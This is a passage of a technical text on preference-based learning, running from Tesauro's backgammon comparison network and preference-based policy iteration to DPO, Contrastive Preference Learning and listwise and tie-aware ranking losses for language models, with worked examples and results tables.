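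With a logistic output unit, the usual choice at the time, the network is a Bradley–Terry model in which each half-network's output is the score. The ranker therefore learns to score every position without being given any scores, and no reinforcement learning maximises the score it learns. After training, one half is enough to score all the legal moves and pick the highest. Hüllermeier, Fürnkranz and colleagues credit Tesauro with the first formal version of this idea in *Label Ranking by Learning Pairwise Preferences* (2008).

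Tesauro divided the positions into five categories and trained a separate network for each. The table shows how often the networks chose the same move as he did in 200 test positions per category. "Bearing in" means bringing the last pieces home, and "bearing off" means removing them from the board.

| Category | Trained on scores | Trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Player bearing off | 82% | 83% |
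| Player bearing in | 54% | 60% |
| Opponent bearing off | 56% | 54% |
| Opponent bearing in | 60% | 66% |
| All other positions | 58% | 65% |

The last category is the largest and hardest, and matters most for strength of play. Its comparison network had about 300 weights, compared with 8,000 for the older one. The win rate against Gammontool, a commercial program from Sun Microsystems, rose from 59 per cent over 500 games to 64 per cent over 2,000. Against Tesauro it rose from roughly 35 to 42 per cent. The samples were small. A seven-point rise on 200 positions is only 14 positions, so chance could account for part of it, but the win rates in the games also rose.

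Tesauro also changed the input along with the training method. The older networks took as input a description of the move itself, in players' terms for local changes on the board such as "slotting" and "stripping", and needed a few precomputed features. The new networks took only the final position. Their training also covered all the alternatives in each position, rather than three or four scored moves. Because the designs differ in all these ways, the experiment can't isolate how much of the gain came from comparisons alone.

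The most visible improvement was in the system's blunders. The older system made an atrocious one about once every two games, often for no reason Tesauro could find. The new system's mistakes were rarer, milder and easier to understand, but he thought some of this might be due to removing noisy scores from the training data. Adding layers to the network didn't help, and he could not explain why. The final ranker was just a weighted sum of 289 inputs describing the board.

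*Preference Learning for Move Prediction and Evaluation Function Approximation in Othello* (Runarsson and Lucas, 2014) compared four ways of learning from human games of the board game Othello, using the same inputs for each. The games came from the French Othello Federation. The first method, pairwise comparison, treated each chosen move as better than every legal alternative. The others estimated the expected payoff from each position, classified moves as chosen or not chosen, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model with a different algorithm. Pairwise comparison gave the best results, both in predicting people's moves and in play, when the researchers also reversed the colours so that one function could serve both players.

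Comparisons may have done better than classification because a classifier has to separate all chosen moves from all rejected ones with a single threshold. But a rejected move in a strong position can lead to a better board than the best available move in a weak one. A comparison only involves moves from the same position, so it avoids this problem.

### Label ranking by pairwise comparison

Tesauro's network can score any move because its only input is the resulting board. *Label ranking* instead starts with a fixed list of actions (the "labels") and learns how their order depends on the state. Hüllermeier and colleagues do this with the pairwise classifiers and votes described earlier, which requires *k*(*k* − 1)/2 classifiers for *k* actions, or 36 for nine.

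Each comparison trains only the classifier for its own pair. If a supervisor has compared asking with the lift in some state, that state becomes one example for the classifier that separates those two actions, and the other classifiers skip it. Incomplete rankings therefore cause no difficulty. In a new state, every classifier outputs a number *R*(*a*, *b*) between 0 and 1, which is its estimate of the probability that *a* is better than *b*. The reverse probability, *R*(*b*, *a*), is 1 − *R*(*a*, *b*). Each action then collects its weighted votes:

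$$S(a)=\sum_{b\neq a}R(a,b).$$

Suppose ten supervisors rank three of the delivery robot's options at the doorway. Five rank asking first, then the lift, then waiting. One ranks asking first, then waiting, then the lift. The other four dislike disturbing people, so they rank the lift first, then waiting, then asking. Classifiers that have learned these proportions perfectly produce the following votes.

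| Action | Against asking | Against the lift | Against waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Lift | 0.4 | – | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Waiting | 0.4 | 0.1 | – | 0.5 |

The lift wins, although six of the ten supervisors would ask first, so a majority prefers asking to each of the other actions. The lift's average place in the ten rankings is 1.7, compared with 1.8 for asking. The action with the better average place wins because, as Hüllermeier and colleagues prove, if the classifiers' probabilities are correct, ordering the actions by weighted votes minimises the expected sum of squared differences between the predicted places and the true ones.

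That is a sensible goal when the whole ranking matters, but an agent that only takes the top action may need a different rule. The developer could choose the ranking that gets the fewest pairs in the wrong order on average, which here puts asking first. The classifiers stay the same and only the final count changes. Finding such a ranking becomes very slow for long lists, but three actions have only six possible orders to check.

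If the classifiers' predictions form a cycle, the weighted vote still returns an order, because it gives narrow wins less weight than clear ones. Exact ties need a tie-breaking rule.

The number of classifiers grows with the square of the number of actions, but training takes less compute than this growth might imply, because each comparison goes to only one classifier and the total number of training examples equals the number of comparisons. Splitting the data can also save time. For example, if there are 1,000 states with all 36 comparisons among nine actions, and the learning algorithm's running time grows with the square of the number of examples, training 36 classifiers on 1,000 examples each takes one thirty-sixth of the time needed to train one classifier on all 36,000.

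Storage is the greater obstacle, since all the classifiers have to stay in memory. Fürnkranz and colleagues recommend the method when there are few comparisons per state and advise against it for very large sets of actions. The method also can't handle an action that nobody has ranked, because its list of actions is fixed. If the robot gained a fifth option at the doorway, the developer would need four new classifiers and comparisons to train them.

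### Preference-based policy iteration

Game records contain whatever positions the players happened to reach. In preference-based policy iteration, the algorithm of Fürnkranz and colleagues, a label ranker is part of a loop that produces its own comparisons:

1. Start with a random policy and choose a sample of states.
2. In each of these states, run several roll-outs of every action with the current policy, until the task ends or a time limit is reached.
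3. Compare the results for each pair of actions. If one is significantly better, add that comparison to the training data.
4. Train a label ranker on all the comparisons. The new policy takes the ranker's top action in every state.
5. Return to step 2 with the new policy, and stop when it is good enough, when it gets worse or after a set number of rounds.

The experiments with this algorithm take every comparison from the simulator, so they don't test whether people could provide the comparisons. A person could in principle take over steps 2 and 3, because steps 4 and 5 don't depend on where the comparisons come from.

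The algorithm modifies an earlier one that trained an ordinary classifier to predict the best action. The earlier algorithm used a state for training only if one action was significantly better than all the others. If two actions were equally good and seven were terrible, it discarded the state, even though the roll-outs had shown which seven to avoid. The ranker can use the 14 comparisons that place a good action above a terrible one.

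### Balancing a pole and driving out of a valley

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this on two standard control problems. In the first, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it, and succeeds if the pole stays up for more than 1,000 steps, or 100 simulated seconds. In the second, a car must roll back and forth to gain enough momentum to leave a steep valley, and succeeds if it needs fewer than 75 steps. Both problems normally have three actions. The researchers also created versions with five, nine and 17 actions by adding intermediate strengths of push or throttle.

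The experiments compared three ways of using the roll-outs. The first was the ordinary classifier, trained on the best action where one existed. The second was a label ranker trained only on comparisons between that best action and each of the others, the kind of information in Tesauro's records. The third was the full method, a label ranker trained on every significant comparison. On each problem, each method was run 750 times for each number of actions, across 75 combinations of settings.

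The table gives the average share of sampled states that produced any training data and the average share of possible comparisons that the method obtained from a state.

| Problem and number of actions | States used: best action only | States used: all comparisons | Comparisons obtained: best action only | Comparisons obtained: all comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, 3 | 59% | 74% | 39% | 63% |
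| Pole, 9 | 27% | 78% | 6% | 54% |
| Car, 3 | 32% | 45% | 21% | 35% |
| Car, 9 | 15% | 54% | 3% | 28% |

The pole problem has nine actions, so each state has 36 possible comparisons. The full method obtained about 20 of them per state, while the methods that required a clear winner obtained two. The roll-outs took the same amount of computation in both cases.

As the number of actions rose, the full method succeeded significantly more often than either alternative and usually needed less simulation to reach a given success rate. Its best success rate stayed roughly constant, while those of the classifier and the ranker trained only on the best action's wins fell similarly. The benefit therefore came from the extra comparisons among lower-ranked actions, not from using a ranker.

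The way the researchers created the extra actions favours this result. Nine strengths of push include many near-duplicates, so there is often a clear worst action but rarely a clear best one. Nine quite different actions might have a clear best one more often, which would shrink the advantage.

These runs also required far more comparisons than a person could make. The experiments used up to 200 states and up to 200 roll-outs per action. With nine actions, that allows up to 360,000 roll-outs per round, for up to ten rounds. A person judging the same 200 states would have to compare 7,200 pairs of actions in each round, or rank all nine actions in each state. Comparing only one pair of actions in each state also worked.

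### Treating simulated patients

In the pole and car problems, the researchers converted numerical rewards from the roll-outs into comparisons. Their second study had no numerical rewards to convert. It used a published mathematical model of chemotherapy, in which an earlier team had trained a policy by conventional reinforcement learning. That team's reward function needed four thresholds and eight scores, including the −60 for a patient's death, and the team noted that these choices strongly influenced the results.

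The state of a simulated patient consists of the tumour size *Y* and the toxicity *X*, a measure of how unwell the treatment has made the patient. Each month the policy chooses a dose *D* of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0, and the two quantities change by

$$\Delta Y=0.15\max(X,X_0)-1.2\,(D-0.5),\qquad \Delta X=0.1\max(Y,Y_0)+1.2\,(D-0.5),$$

where $X_0$ and $Y_0$ are the starting values. A tumour that has shrunk to zero doesn't return. The risk of death rises with the sum of tumour size and toxicity.

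For example, suppose a patient has a tumour size of 1.5 and a toxicity of 0.5. A month on the highest dose shrinks the tumour to about 0.98 but raises toxicity to 1.25. A month on the lowest dose lowers toxicity to 0.17, but the tumour grows to about 2.06. To say which result is better, someone has to decide how much toxicity a smaller tumour is worth.

Fürnkranz and colleagues left that question unanswered. They compared pairs of complete six-month treatments by three rules. A treatment the patient survives is better than one the patient doesn't survive. If the patient dies under both, the two are incomparable. If the patient survives both, one treatment is better only if it is at least as good on both peak toxicity and final tumour size, and strictly better on one of them. Many pairs are therefore incomparable and contribute no training data.

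Because treatments have random outcomes, the researchers still needed a rule for turning comparisons of treatments into comparisons of doses. The general definition appears in a shorter paper on the same algorithm by Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011):

$$a\succ b \iff P\big(\tau(a)\sqsupset\tau(b)\big)>P\big(\tau(b)\sqsupset\tau(a)\big).$$

Here τ(*a*) is the random trajectory that results from taking action *a* and then following the current policy, and ⊐ means "is better than". In the study, the program simulated ten pairs of treatments for each pair of doses and counted the wins. It then ran a sign test, which checks whether one side wins more often than chance would explain, and recorded a comparison if the result was significant at the 10 per cent level. When all ten pairs are comparable, significance requires at least eight wins.

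The counting rule still determines how much a death matters, even though nobody had to assign it a number. Suppose one dose gives the better result in nine pairs and kills the patient in the tenth. The program records that dose as better, nine to one, because a death counts as one lost comparison, just like a slightly larger tumour. A reward of −60 for a death is also arbitrary, but it is visible and easy to change.

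The researchers trained a policy on 1,000 simulated patients and tested it on 200 new ones. They compared it with four policies that each gave a fixed dose and with one that picked doses at random. No random mixture of the four fixed doses achieved both smaller tumours and lower toxicity than the learned policy. The learned policy also had the lowest death rate, and the differences were statistically significant.

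This shows that a policy can learn something useful from partly ordered outcomes. But the comparison did not include the earlier team's policy, so it doesn't show whether the treatments were better or worse than those learned from numerical rewards. Fixed and random doses are also easy to beat, because they don't depend on the patient's condition.

### Learning from chess annotations

Annotated chess games can supply comparisons from people instead of a simulator. Professional players have annotated tens of thousands of games without time pressure, and their marks on different moves from the same position can be used to rank those moves. Wirth and Fürnkranz, in *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations* (2012), extracted these comparisons from a commercial database of more than five million games.

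Only 86,767 of the games had annotations. They contained 1.67 million annotated moves but yielded just 190,143 usable comparisons, because most annotated moves were the only ones annotated in their positions. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the comparisons directly contradicted each other.

The researchers used the comparisons to set the 16 weights in the scoring function of Cuckoo, a strong open-source chess program. The function adds up features of a position, such as the difference in material and the safety of the king, each multiplied by a weight. If a move leading to position *p* is better than one leading to position *q*, the weights *w* should satisfy

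$$\sum_{i=1}^{16} w_i\,\big(\phi_i(p)-\phi_i(q)\big)>0,$$

where $\phi_i(p)$ is the value of feature *i* in position *p*. A standard ranking algorithm then looked for weights that satisfied as many of these conditions as possible. As in Tesauro's network, the result is a score for positions. Cuckoo doesn't simply take the move with the highest score, though. It searches many moves ahead and applies the score to the positions it reaches.

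Positions in the middle of an exchange are misleading, because a player may be a piece down for one move before recapturing. So the researchers followed the annotator's suggested continuation, if there was one, and then searched ahead to a quieter position before computing the features.

The learned weights agreed with the annotators on 65 per cent of the held-out comparisons. Cuckoo's original weights agreed on 66 per cent, and the best non-linear model, which the researchers couldn't easily plug into the program, on 69 per cent. In play, however, the learned versions stayed well below the original program, which rated 2966 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about five games in eight. They did beat a version with random weights, which rated 2332, and they improved with more data. Two scoring functions can thus agree with experts almost equally often and still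 play at very different levels, because the agreement rate counts all errors equally, including those that lose games.

Wirth and Fürnkranz looked for the cause in a second study, *Preference Learning from Annotated Game Databases* (2014). They added the annotators' marks on whole positions, which gave 5.05 million comparisons between positions from the same game. Weights learned from these comparisons led to much better play than weights learned from the marks on moves. Because the two sets of comparisons differed in size, it's hard to say whether position marks are more informative in themselves. But using all the position comparisons gave little improvement over using a tenth of them, so quantity was no longer the main limit.

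The learned weights undervalued material, the most basic consideration in chess. Wirth and Fürnkranz suspected that this was because annotators mark only positions where the evaluation is in some doubt, and not, for example, those where a player has lost a queen for nothing. To test this, they took positions marked as decisive for one side, removed another piece from the losing side, and added the results to the data as even worse positions. These artificial examples led to stronger play than any of the human data alone. Adding positions in which a player had resigned brought no further gain, and the original hand-set weights still played best.

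Tesauro's records don't have this gap. They treat the chosen move as better than every alternative among all 20 legal moves, so the training data include the terrible moves that no expert would discuss. However, the records don't rank the rejected moves against each other, and the pole and car experiments show that such a ranking can be valuable. A supervisor who ranks the delivery robot's options only in puzzling situations would create the same gap as the chess annotators. The robot might learn fine distinctions between asking and taking the lift but never learn that it should not drive down the stairs. Adding some obviously bad actions to the lists is an easy remedy, because people can rank them last without much thought.

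Wirth and Fürnkranz concluded that annotations need to be combined with other training, such as self-play. The program would first learn from the experts, then learn from experience what they had left out.

### When do local orders give a good policy?

Cuckoo's search can make up for some errors in its scores. An agent that just takes its ranker's top action has no search to do this, so its choices in individual states must lead to good behaviour over time. With numerical returns they do, by the policy improvement theorem, provided that the comparisons correctly reflect expected returns under the current policy. Fürnkranz and colleagues left open the case where there are only preferences between trajectories, asking which conditions on those preferences guarantee that the orders of actions in individual states determine a globally optimal policy.

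Some condition is necessary because comparing actions by how often they win can fail even in a single state. Suppose three treatments each have three equally likely outcomes, and number the nine outcomes from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). Treatment A leads to outcome 2, 4 or 9, treatment B to 1, 6 or 8, and treatment C to 3, 5 or 7. A gives a better outcome than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B beats C in five of nine, and C beats A in five of nine. The policy therefore has no best treatment to choose, even though every pair of outcomes has a clear order and every comparison between treatments is correct.

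A sequence of decisions adds another difficulty. With numerical rewards, the Bellman equation links the value of a state to the values of the states after it. If the robot discovers a better way to leave the lift, the learner can work out how much the value of taking the lift rises. Fürnkranz and colleagues described a preference-based counterpart to this equation as the key missing link. Without one, a learner that finds that one action beats another at the lift door can't work out whether its ranking of actions at the trolley should change. It has to run new roll-outs from the trolley or ask the supervisor to rank the actions there again.

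## Fitting a policy's probabilities to collected rankings

A ranker orders the actions, and the agent takes the top one. A neural-network policy already gives every action a probability, so it can serve as the ranking model. Training raises the probability that the policy assigns to the order the person gave, and the developer doesn't have to turn a ranker into a policy afterwards.

### One ranking and one training step

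Suppose a policy gives four actions, A, B, C and D, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a person ranks them B, A, C, D. Let the score of each action in the Plackett–Luce model be the logarithm of its probability. Exponentiating the score gives back the probability, so the likelihood of the person's ranking is

$$0.3\times\frac{0.4}{0.4+0.2+0.1}\times\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.1}=0.3\times\frac47\times\frac23\approx 0.114.$$

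Training raises the logarithm of this number. A network usually outputs *logits*, unrestricted numbers that it exponentiates and rescales into probabilities that add up to one. Each choice in the ranking pushes up the chosen action's logit by one minus its current share, and pushes down the logit of every other remaining action by that action's share.

| Action | Choosing B from four | Choosing A from three | Choosing C from two | Total |
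|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.400 | +0.429 | – | +0.029 |
| B | +0.700 | – | – | +0.700 |
| C | −0.200 | −0.286 | +0.333 | −0.152 |
| D | −0.100 | −0.143 | −0.333 | −0.576 |

A step of size one adds the totals to the logits and changes the probabilities to about 0.33, 0.49, 0.14 and 0.05. The likelihood of the ranking roughly doubles, to 0.24. A's probability falls even though its logit rises slightly, because B's logit rises much more.

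If the developer keeps only the comparison "B over A", the policy gives it a probability of 0.3/0.7, or 3/7, so the gradient is +0.571 for B, −0.571 for A and zero for C and D. One step changes the probabilities of A, B, C and D to 0.21, 0.50, 0.19 and 0.09. B gains about as much as before, but A loses almost half its probability, and a second step takes it below C. If training continued, A, which the person ranked second, would end up less probable than the action ranked last.

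Most of that damage comes from discarding comparisons, not from using pairs. If the developer trains on all six pairs in the ranking, the gradients are −0.04, +1.22, −0.40 and −0.78, close in direction to those from the whole ranking.

### Where conflicting rankings lead

Repeating the step on a single ranking drives the probability of B towards one. When people disagree, the policy ends up between their preferences. For example, if three quarters of them rank B above A and the data contain no other comparison, the loss is smallest when B is three times as probable as A.

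Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, interpret this fitting as estimating a probability distribution. They assume people choose between any two options in proportion to the options' probabilities under some underlying preference distribution. With enough comparisons, a policy that uses its log-probabilities as scores then recovers exactly that distribution. Such a policy reproduces the spread of opinion, as if it picked a supervisor at random each time, rather than always taking the most popular action.

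Dumoulin and colleagues also warn that these methods may have trouble when annotators hold diverse views. The voting example shows why. Six of the ten supervisors ranked asking first and the other four ranked it last, while nine of the ten preferred the lift to waiting. A Bradley–Terry model that matched the 6-to-4 odds for asking over the lift and the 9-to-1 odds for the lift over waiting would predict that people prefer asking to waiting 93 per cent of the time, but only 60 per cent of the supervisors do. No set of probabilities fits all three comparisons, so the fitted probabilities depend on what the developer puts into the loss.

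| What the policy fits | Asking | Lift | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices only | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| All pairs, weighted equally | 40% | 46% | 14% |
| Complete rankings | 34% | 47% | 19% |

The pairwise fit puts the lift first for the same reason the weighted vote did. When the fit's loss is at its minimum, each action's predicted number of wins equals its number of wins in the data. Using more of each ranking can therefore change which action the robot is most likely to choose, even though the supervisors and their rankings are the same.

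### The Dual-Feedback Actor

If people's preferences reflect action values, we can work out how the fitted policy relates to the one that reinforcement learning would find. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, do this for an algorithm they call the Dual-Feedback Actor. Its data consist of states *s*, each with a preferred action $a^+$ and a rejected action $a^-$. The policy predicts the preference with probability

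$$P_\pi(a^+\succ a^-\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a^+\mid s)^{\alpha}}{\pi(a^+\mid s)^{\alpha}+\pi(a^-\mid s)^{\alpha}},$$

and training minimises the average negative logarithm of this prediction:

$$\mathcal L(\pi)=-\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\big(\alpha\log\pi(a^+\mid s)-\alpha\log\pi(a^-\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

The loss uses no reward model or reference policy. The positive number α determines how strongly the policy must favor one action over another to match a given level of agreement among people. If people prefer B to A three times out of four, the matching policy makes B three times as likely as A when α = 1, and nine times as likely when α = 0.5.

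The theorem concerns *entropy-regularised* reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximises its return plus a bonus for varied behaviour. The bonus in each state is λ times the policy's entropy, $\mathcal H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, which is largest when all actions are equally probable. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ now denote the best achievable total of rewards and bonuses after taking action *a* in state *s*. Khorasani and colleagues assume that people follow a Bradley–Terry model on these values,

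$$P^*(a\succ b\mid s)=\sigma\big(\kappa\,[Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,b)]\big),$$

where κ describes how consistently people prefer the better action. They also assume that the policy has a separately adjustable, positive probability for every action in every state, and that the data contain all pairs of actions equally often. The result is about the expected loss, so it describes unlimited data.

The argument takes three steps:

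1. For any one pair, the expected loss is smallest when the policy's prediction equals the true preference probability.
2. Both probabilities are logistic functions, so they are equal exactly when $\alpha\,[\log\pi(a\mid s)-\log\pi(b\mid s)]=\kappa\,[Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,b)]$. A policy can satisfy this for all pairs at once by setting $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ to $\kappa Q^*(s,a)/\alpha$ plus a constant.
3. The probabilities must add up to one, which fixes the constant. The only minimiser is therefore

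$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\kappa Q^*(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{b}\exp\big(\kappa Q^*(s,b)/\alpha\big)}.$$

It remains to show that this is the entropy-regularised optimum. In each state, the optimal policy maximises its average action value plus the bonus. If we write $\pi_\lambda$ for the policy proportional to $\exp(Q^*/\lambda)$, that quantity equals

$$\sum_a\pi(a)Q^*(a)+\lambda\mathcal H(\pi)=\lambda\log\sum_a\exp\big(Q^*(a)/\lambda\big)-\lambda\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda).$$

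Here $D(\pi\|\rho)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log[\pi(a)/\rho(a)]$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Only the last term depends on π, so the maximum is at $\pi_\lambda$. The preference loss has the same solution when λ = α/κ.

If the doorway values from earlier (−3 for asking, −5 for taking the lift, −9 for waiting and −17 for pushing) are the entropy-regularised values for λ = 2, the matching policy asks 70 per cent of the time, takes the lift 26 per cent, waits 4 per cent and almost never pushes.

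The assumption about people is the least secure part. It requires them to judge actions by the best continuation, and in principle to count a bonus for variety that no supervisor would think of. It also requires κ to be the same in every situation, though people may be more consistent in familiar ones. A developer who doesn't know κ can't choose α to get a particular λ. Not knowing κ matters less, because a wrong α makes the policy too random or too greedy but doesn't change how it orders actions.

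Equal sampling of pairs is a milder condition. If the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, any mixture of pairs gives the same answer, as long as chains of comparisons connect all the actions. If no comparison connects an action to the rest, its probability is undetermined.

The paper's experiments covered six simulated control tasks. A program, not people, generated the preferences by comparing action values from a critic trained on numerical rewards. The agents generally matched or beat a standard entropy-regularised algorithm that used those rewards directly. This supports the claim that comparisons can carry the information in action values, but it doesn't test the assumption about people.

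Training was sensitive to α in a separate grid-world experiment, in which simulated annotators compared whole trajectories. The best setting was 0.001. At α = 1 the agent learned almost nothing, and at 0.00000001 its behaviour became too random. According to the theorem, a smaller α gives a greedier policy, so the randomness at the smallest value was probably due to slow training. Because α also multiplies the gradient, a tiny value leaves the policy near its starting point.

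### Direct preference optimization

A language model has learned a great deal before preference training starts, and a developer wants to keep most of it. The usual objective therefore replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for leaving a reference policy. For a single decision with reward *r*, it is

$$\max_\pi\;\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)-\beta\,D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

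The derivation of DPO by Rafailov and colleagues starts from this problem. Define

$$\pi_r(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\exp\big(r(s,a)/\beta\big)}{Z(s)},\qquad Z(s)=\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\exp\big(r(s,a)/\beta\big).$$

By the same rearrangement as above, the objective equals $\beta\log Z(s)-\beta D(\pi\|\pi_r)$, so the best policy is $\pi_r$. Computing it directly is impractical for a language model, because *Z* is a sum over every possible answer. But solving for the reward gives the formula from the first section, in which *Z* cancels from any comparison within a state. This leaves the score

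$$f_\pi(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

For pairs, the score goes into the Bradley–Terry model, and for rankings of *K* actions it goes into Plackett–Luce:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pair}}=-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(f_\pi(s,a^+)-f_\pi(s,a^-)\big)\big],$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rank}}=-\mathbb E\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{\exp f_\pi(s,a_{(k)})}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp f_\pi(s,a_{(j)})}\right].$$

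DPO measures fit by how the policy's probabilities have changed relative to the reference policy, rather than by the probabilities alone. In the example with four actions, let the starting policy be the reference and set β = 1. All four scores start at zero, so each of the 24 possible rankings has the same probability, even though the policy already places C above D. The gradient on A is now +0.417 instead of +0.029, so A gains probability this time. One step gives probabilities of 0.42, 0.44, 0.13 and 0.02.

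For the same reason, the finished policy can still favour the less preferred action. The optimal policy's odds of B against A are the reference odds multiplied by the odds that people prefer B to A, with the preference odds raised to the power 1/β. If the reference favours A by 10 to 1 and people prefer B by 3 to 1, the optimal policy favours A by 10 to 3 when β = 1, and B by about 1.6 to 1 when β = 0.4. A developer who wants people's preferences to outweigh a reference that strongly favours the other action therefore has to choose a small β.

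Rafailov and colleagues call $f_\pi$ an implicit reward. They prove that if the reference gives every answer a positive probability, $f_\pi$ can represent every reward compatible with a Plackett–Luce model, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. Choosing a policy fixes that amount, because the average of $\exp(f_\pi/\beta)$ under the reference must equal one. Replacing the reward network with the policy therefore doesn't limit which preferences training can express. Anyone with both policies can also score an answer that nobody has ranked.

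The implicit reward also controls how strongly each pair affects training. The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with weight

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(f_\pi(s,a^-)-f_\pi(s,a^+)\big).$$

Ignoring the factor β, the weight is 0.88 for a pair that the policy gets wrong by two points and 0.12 for one that it gets right by two points. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting. Pairs that the policy already gets right always keep some weight.

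### Contrastive Preference Learning for many steps

DPO treats an answer as one decision. *Contrastive Preference Learning* extends the idea to tasks with many steps by starting from advantages. In entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, with α as the weight of the entropy bonus, the optimal policy is proportional to $\exp(Q^*/\alpha)$. The corresponding state value is $V^*(s)=\alpha\log\sum_a\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\alpha)$, so

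$$\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)=A^*(s,a).$$

The log-probability of an action, multiplied by α, is exactly its optimal advantage. If people prefer stretches of behaviour with less regret, which means a larger sum of advantages, the policy can predict their choice between two segments $\tau^+$ and $\tau^-$:

$$P_\pi(\tau^+\succ\tau^-)=\sigma\left(\sum_{t}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t^+\mid s_t^+)-\sum_{t}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)\right).$$

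The loss is again the average negative logarithm. If both segments start in the same state and contain one action each, this loss is the same as the Dual-Feedback Actor's.

Suppose the policy gives the two actions in one segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the two in another 0.5 and 0.1. With α and γ equal to one, the predicted probability that people choose the first segment is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05), or 0.8. If they do choose it, training pushes up the log-probabilities of both its actions by the same amount, even if one was a mistake. Separating good actions from bad ones requires other comparisons in which the mistake is in the losing segment. An action ranking avoids this problem because each comparison involves only one decision.

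Working with a policy's probabilities, which always add up to one, also rules out advantages that no optimal policy would produce. A network that learned advantages freely could output such values. *Contrastive Preference Learning* uses this property to prove that its result is always the optimal policy for some reward function. This guarantee doesn't show that the policy is good, because any policy with positive probabilities, even a bad one, is optimal for the reward $r(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Only the separate result for unlimited data connects the policy to what people want.

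The experiments used six simulated robot-arm tasks. Behaviour was recorded from policies that succeeded about half the time, and a program labelled the segments using an expert agent's action values. The simplest alternative method imitated all the segments, then only the preferred ones. When the program compared every pair among 2,500 segments, the contrastive loss did better than imitation on all six tasks. It raised success at opening a drawer from 63 to 84 per cent, but at pressing a button only from 22 to 25 per cent. The rejected segments therefore contain useful information that imitating the preferred ones leaves out, although how much depends on the task.

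### Whole lists for language models

Developers of language models often sample several answers to a prompt but train on only the best and the worst. Work from 2026 examines how much it would help to train on the other answers too. The evidence so far suggests that replacing a pairwise loss with a Plackett–Luce loss gives a small improvement, and that other changes to the loss matter more.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, compared pairwise DPO with its Plackett–Luce version, training both for the same number of steps. For each prompt, five language models generated answers and a reward model ranked them. The researchers then ordered test answers by the trained policy's length-adjusted log-probability and compared this order with the reward model's using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

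| Policy (Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.031 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.100 |
| DPO on whole rankings | 0.113 |
| New loss, total-variation form | 0.149 |
| New loss, reverse-KL form | 0.165 |

Using whole rankings instead of pairs produced a gain of 0.013 here and about 0.005 in each of two other models. Haldar and colleagues' new losses produced larger gains. They reward high-ranked answers and penalise low-ranked ones through separate terms, with more weight on answers that are far apart in the ranking. The total-variation form, for example, passes each answer's implicit reward through a logistic function, so an answer whose reward is already extreme has little further influence.

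All these correlations are low. The best policy in the table gave its highest length-adjusted probability to the top-ranked answer 29 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing among five answers. Part of the reason may be that the test ranks answers by the policy's probability alone, while training fits the change in probability from the reference policy. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that the policy's own probabilities rank the answers correctly.

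The quality of generated text followed a similar pattern when a language model compared each trained model's answers with those of its untrained counterpart. Across four models, Plackett–Luce DPO won 49 to 69 per cent of comparisons, and the total-variation loss won 55 to 95 per cent. The experiments used only rankings in which the reward model's scores were well separated, so human rankings with near-ties could give different results.

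Ties are a problem in themselves. If two answers are both correct, Plackett–Luce needs an order between them, and an arbitrary order teaches the policy a distinction that doesn't exist. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, compare each answer only with those that are strictly worse. For answer *i*, with $W_i$ the set of worse answers, their loss is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp f_\pi(s,a_i)}{\exp f_\pi(s,a_i)+\sum_{k\in W_i}\exp f_\pi(s,a_k)}.$$

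The tie-aware loss averages this term over all answers that have at least one worse answer. In the earlier example, the policy has probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and we use plain log-probabilities as scores. If A and B are both right and C and D are both wrong, forcing the order B, A, C, D gives gradients of +0.03 for A and +0.70 for B. The tie-aware loss gives +0.21 and +0.25, so both correct answers gain.

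Liu and colleagues tested this with eight answers per prompt on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and programming (APPS). They ranked the answers automatically, by checking the final answer or counting how many tests a program passed. The table gives accuracy in per cent. PRO is a Plackett–Luce loss over a strict order, and LiPO weights pairs of answers by how much they affect the ranking.

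| Loss | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best and worst answer | 87.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
| PRO | 88.8 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| LiPO | 89.7 | 85.4 | 69.0 |
| Tie-aware loss | 92.4 | 87.4 | 72.9 |

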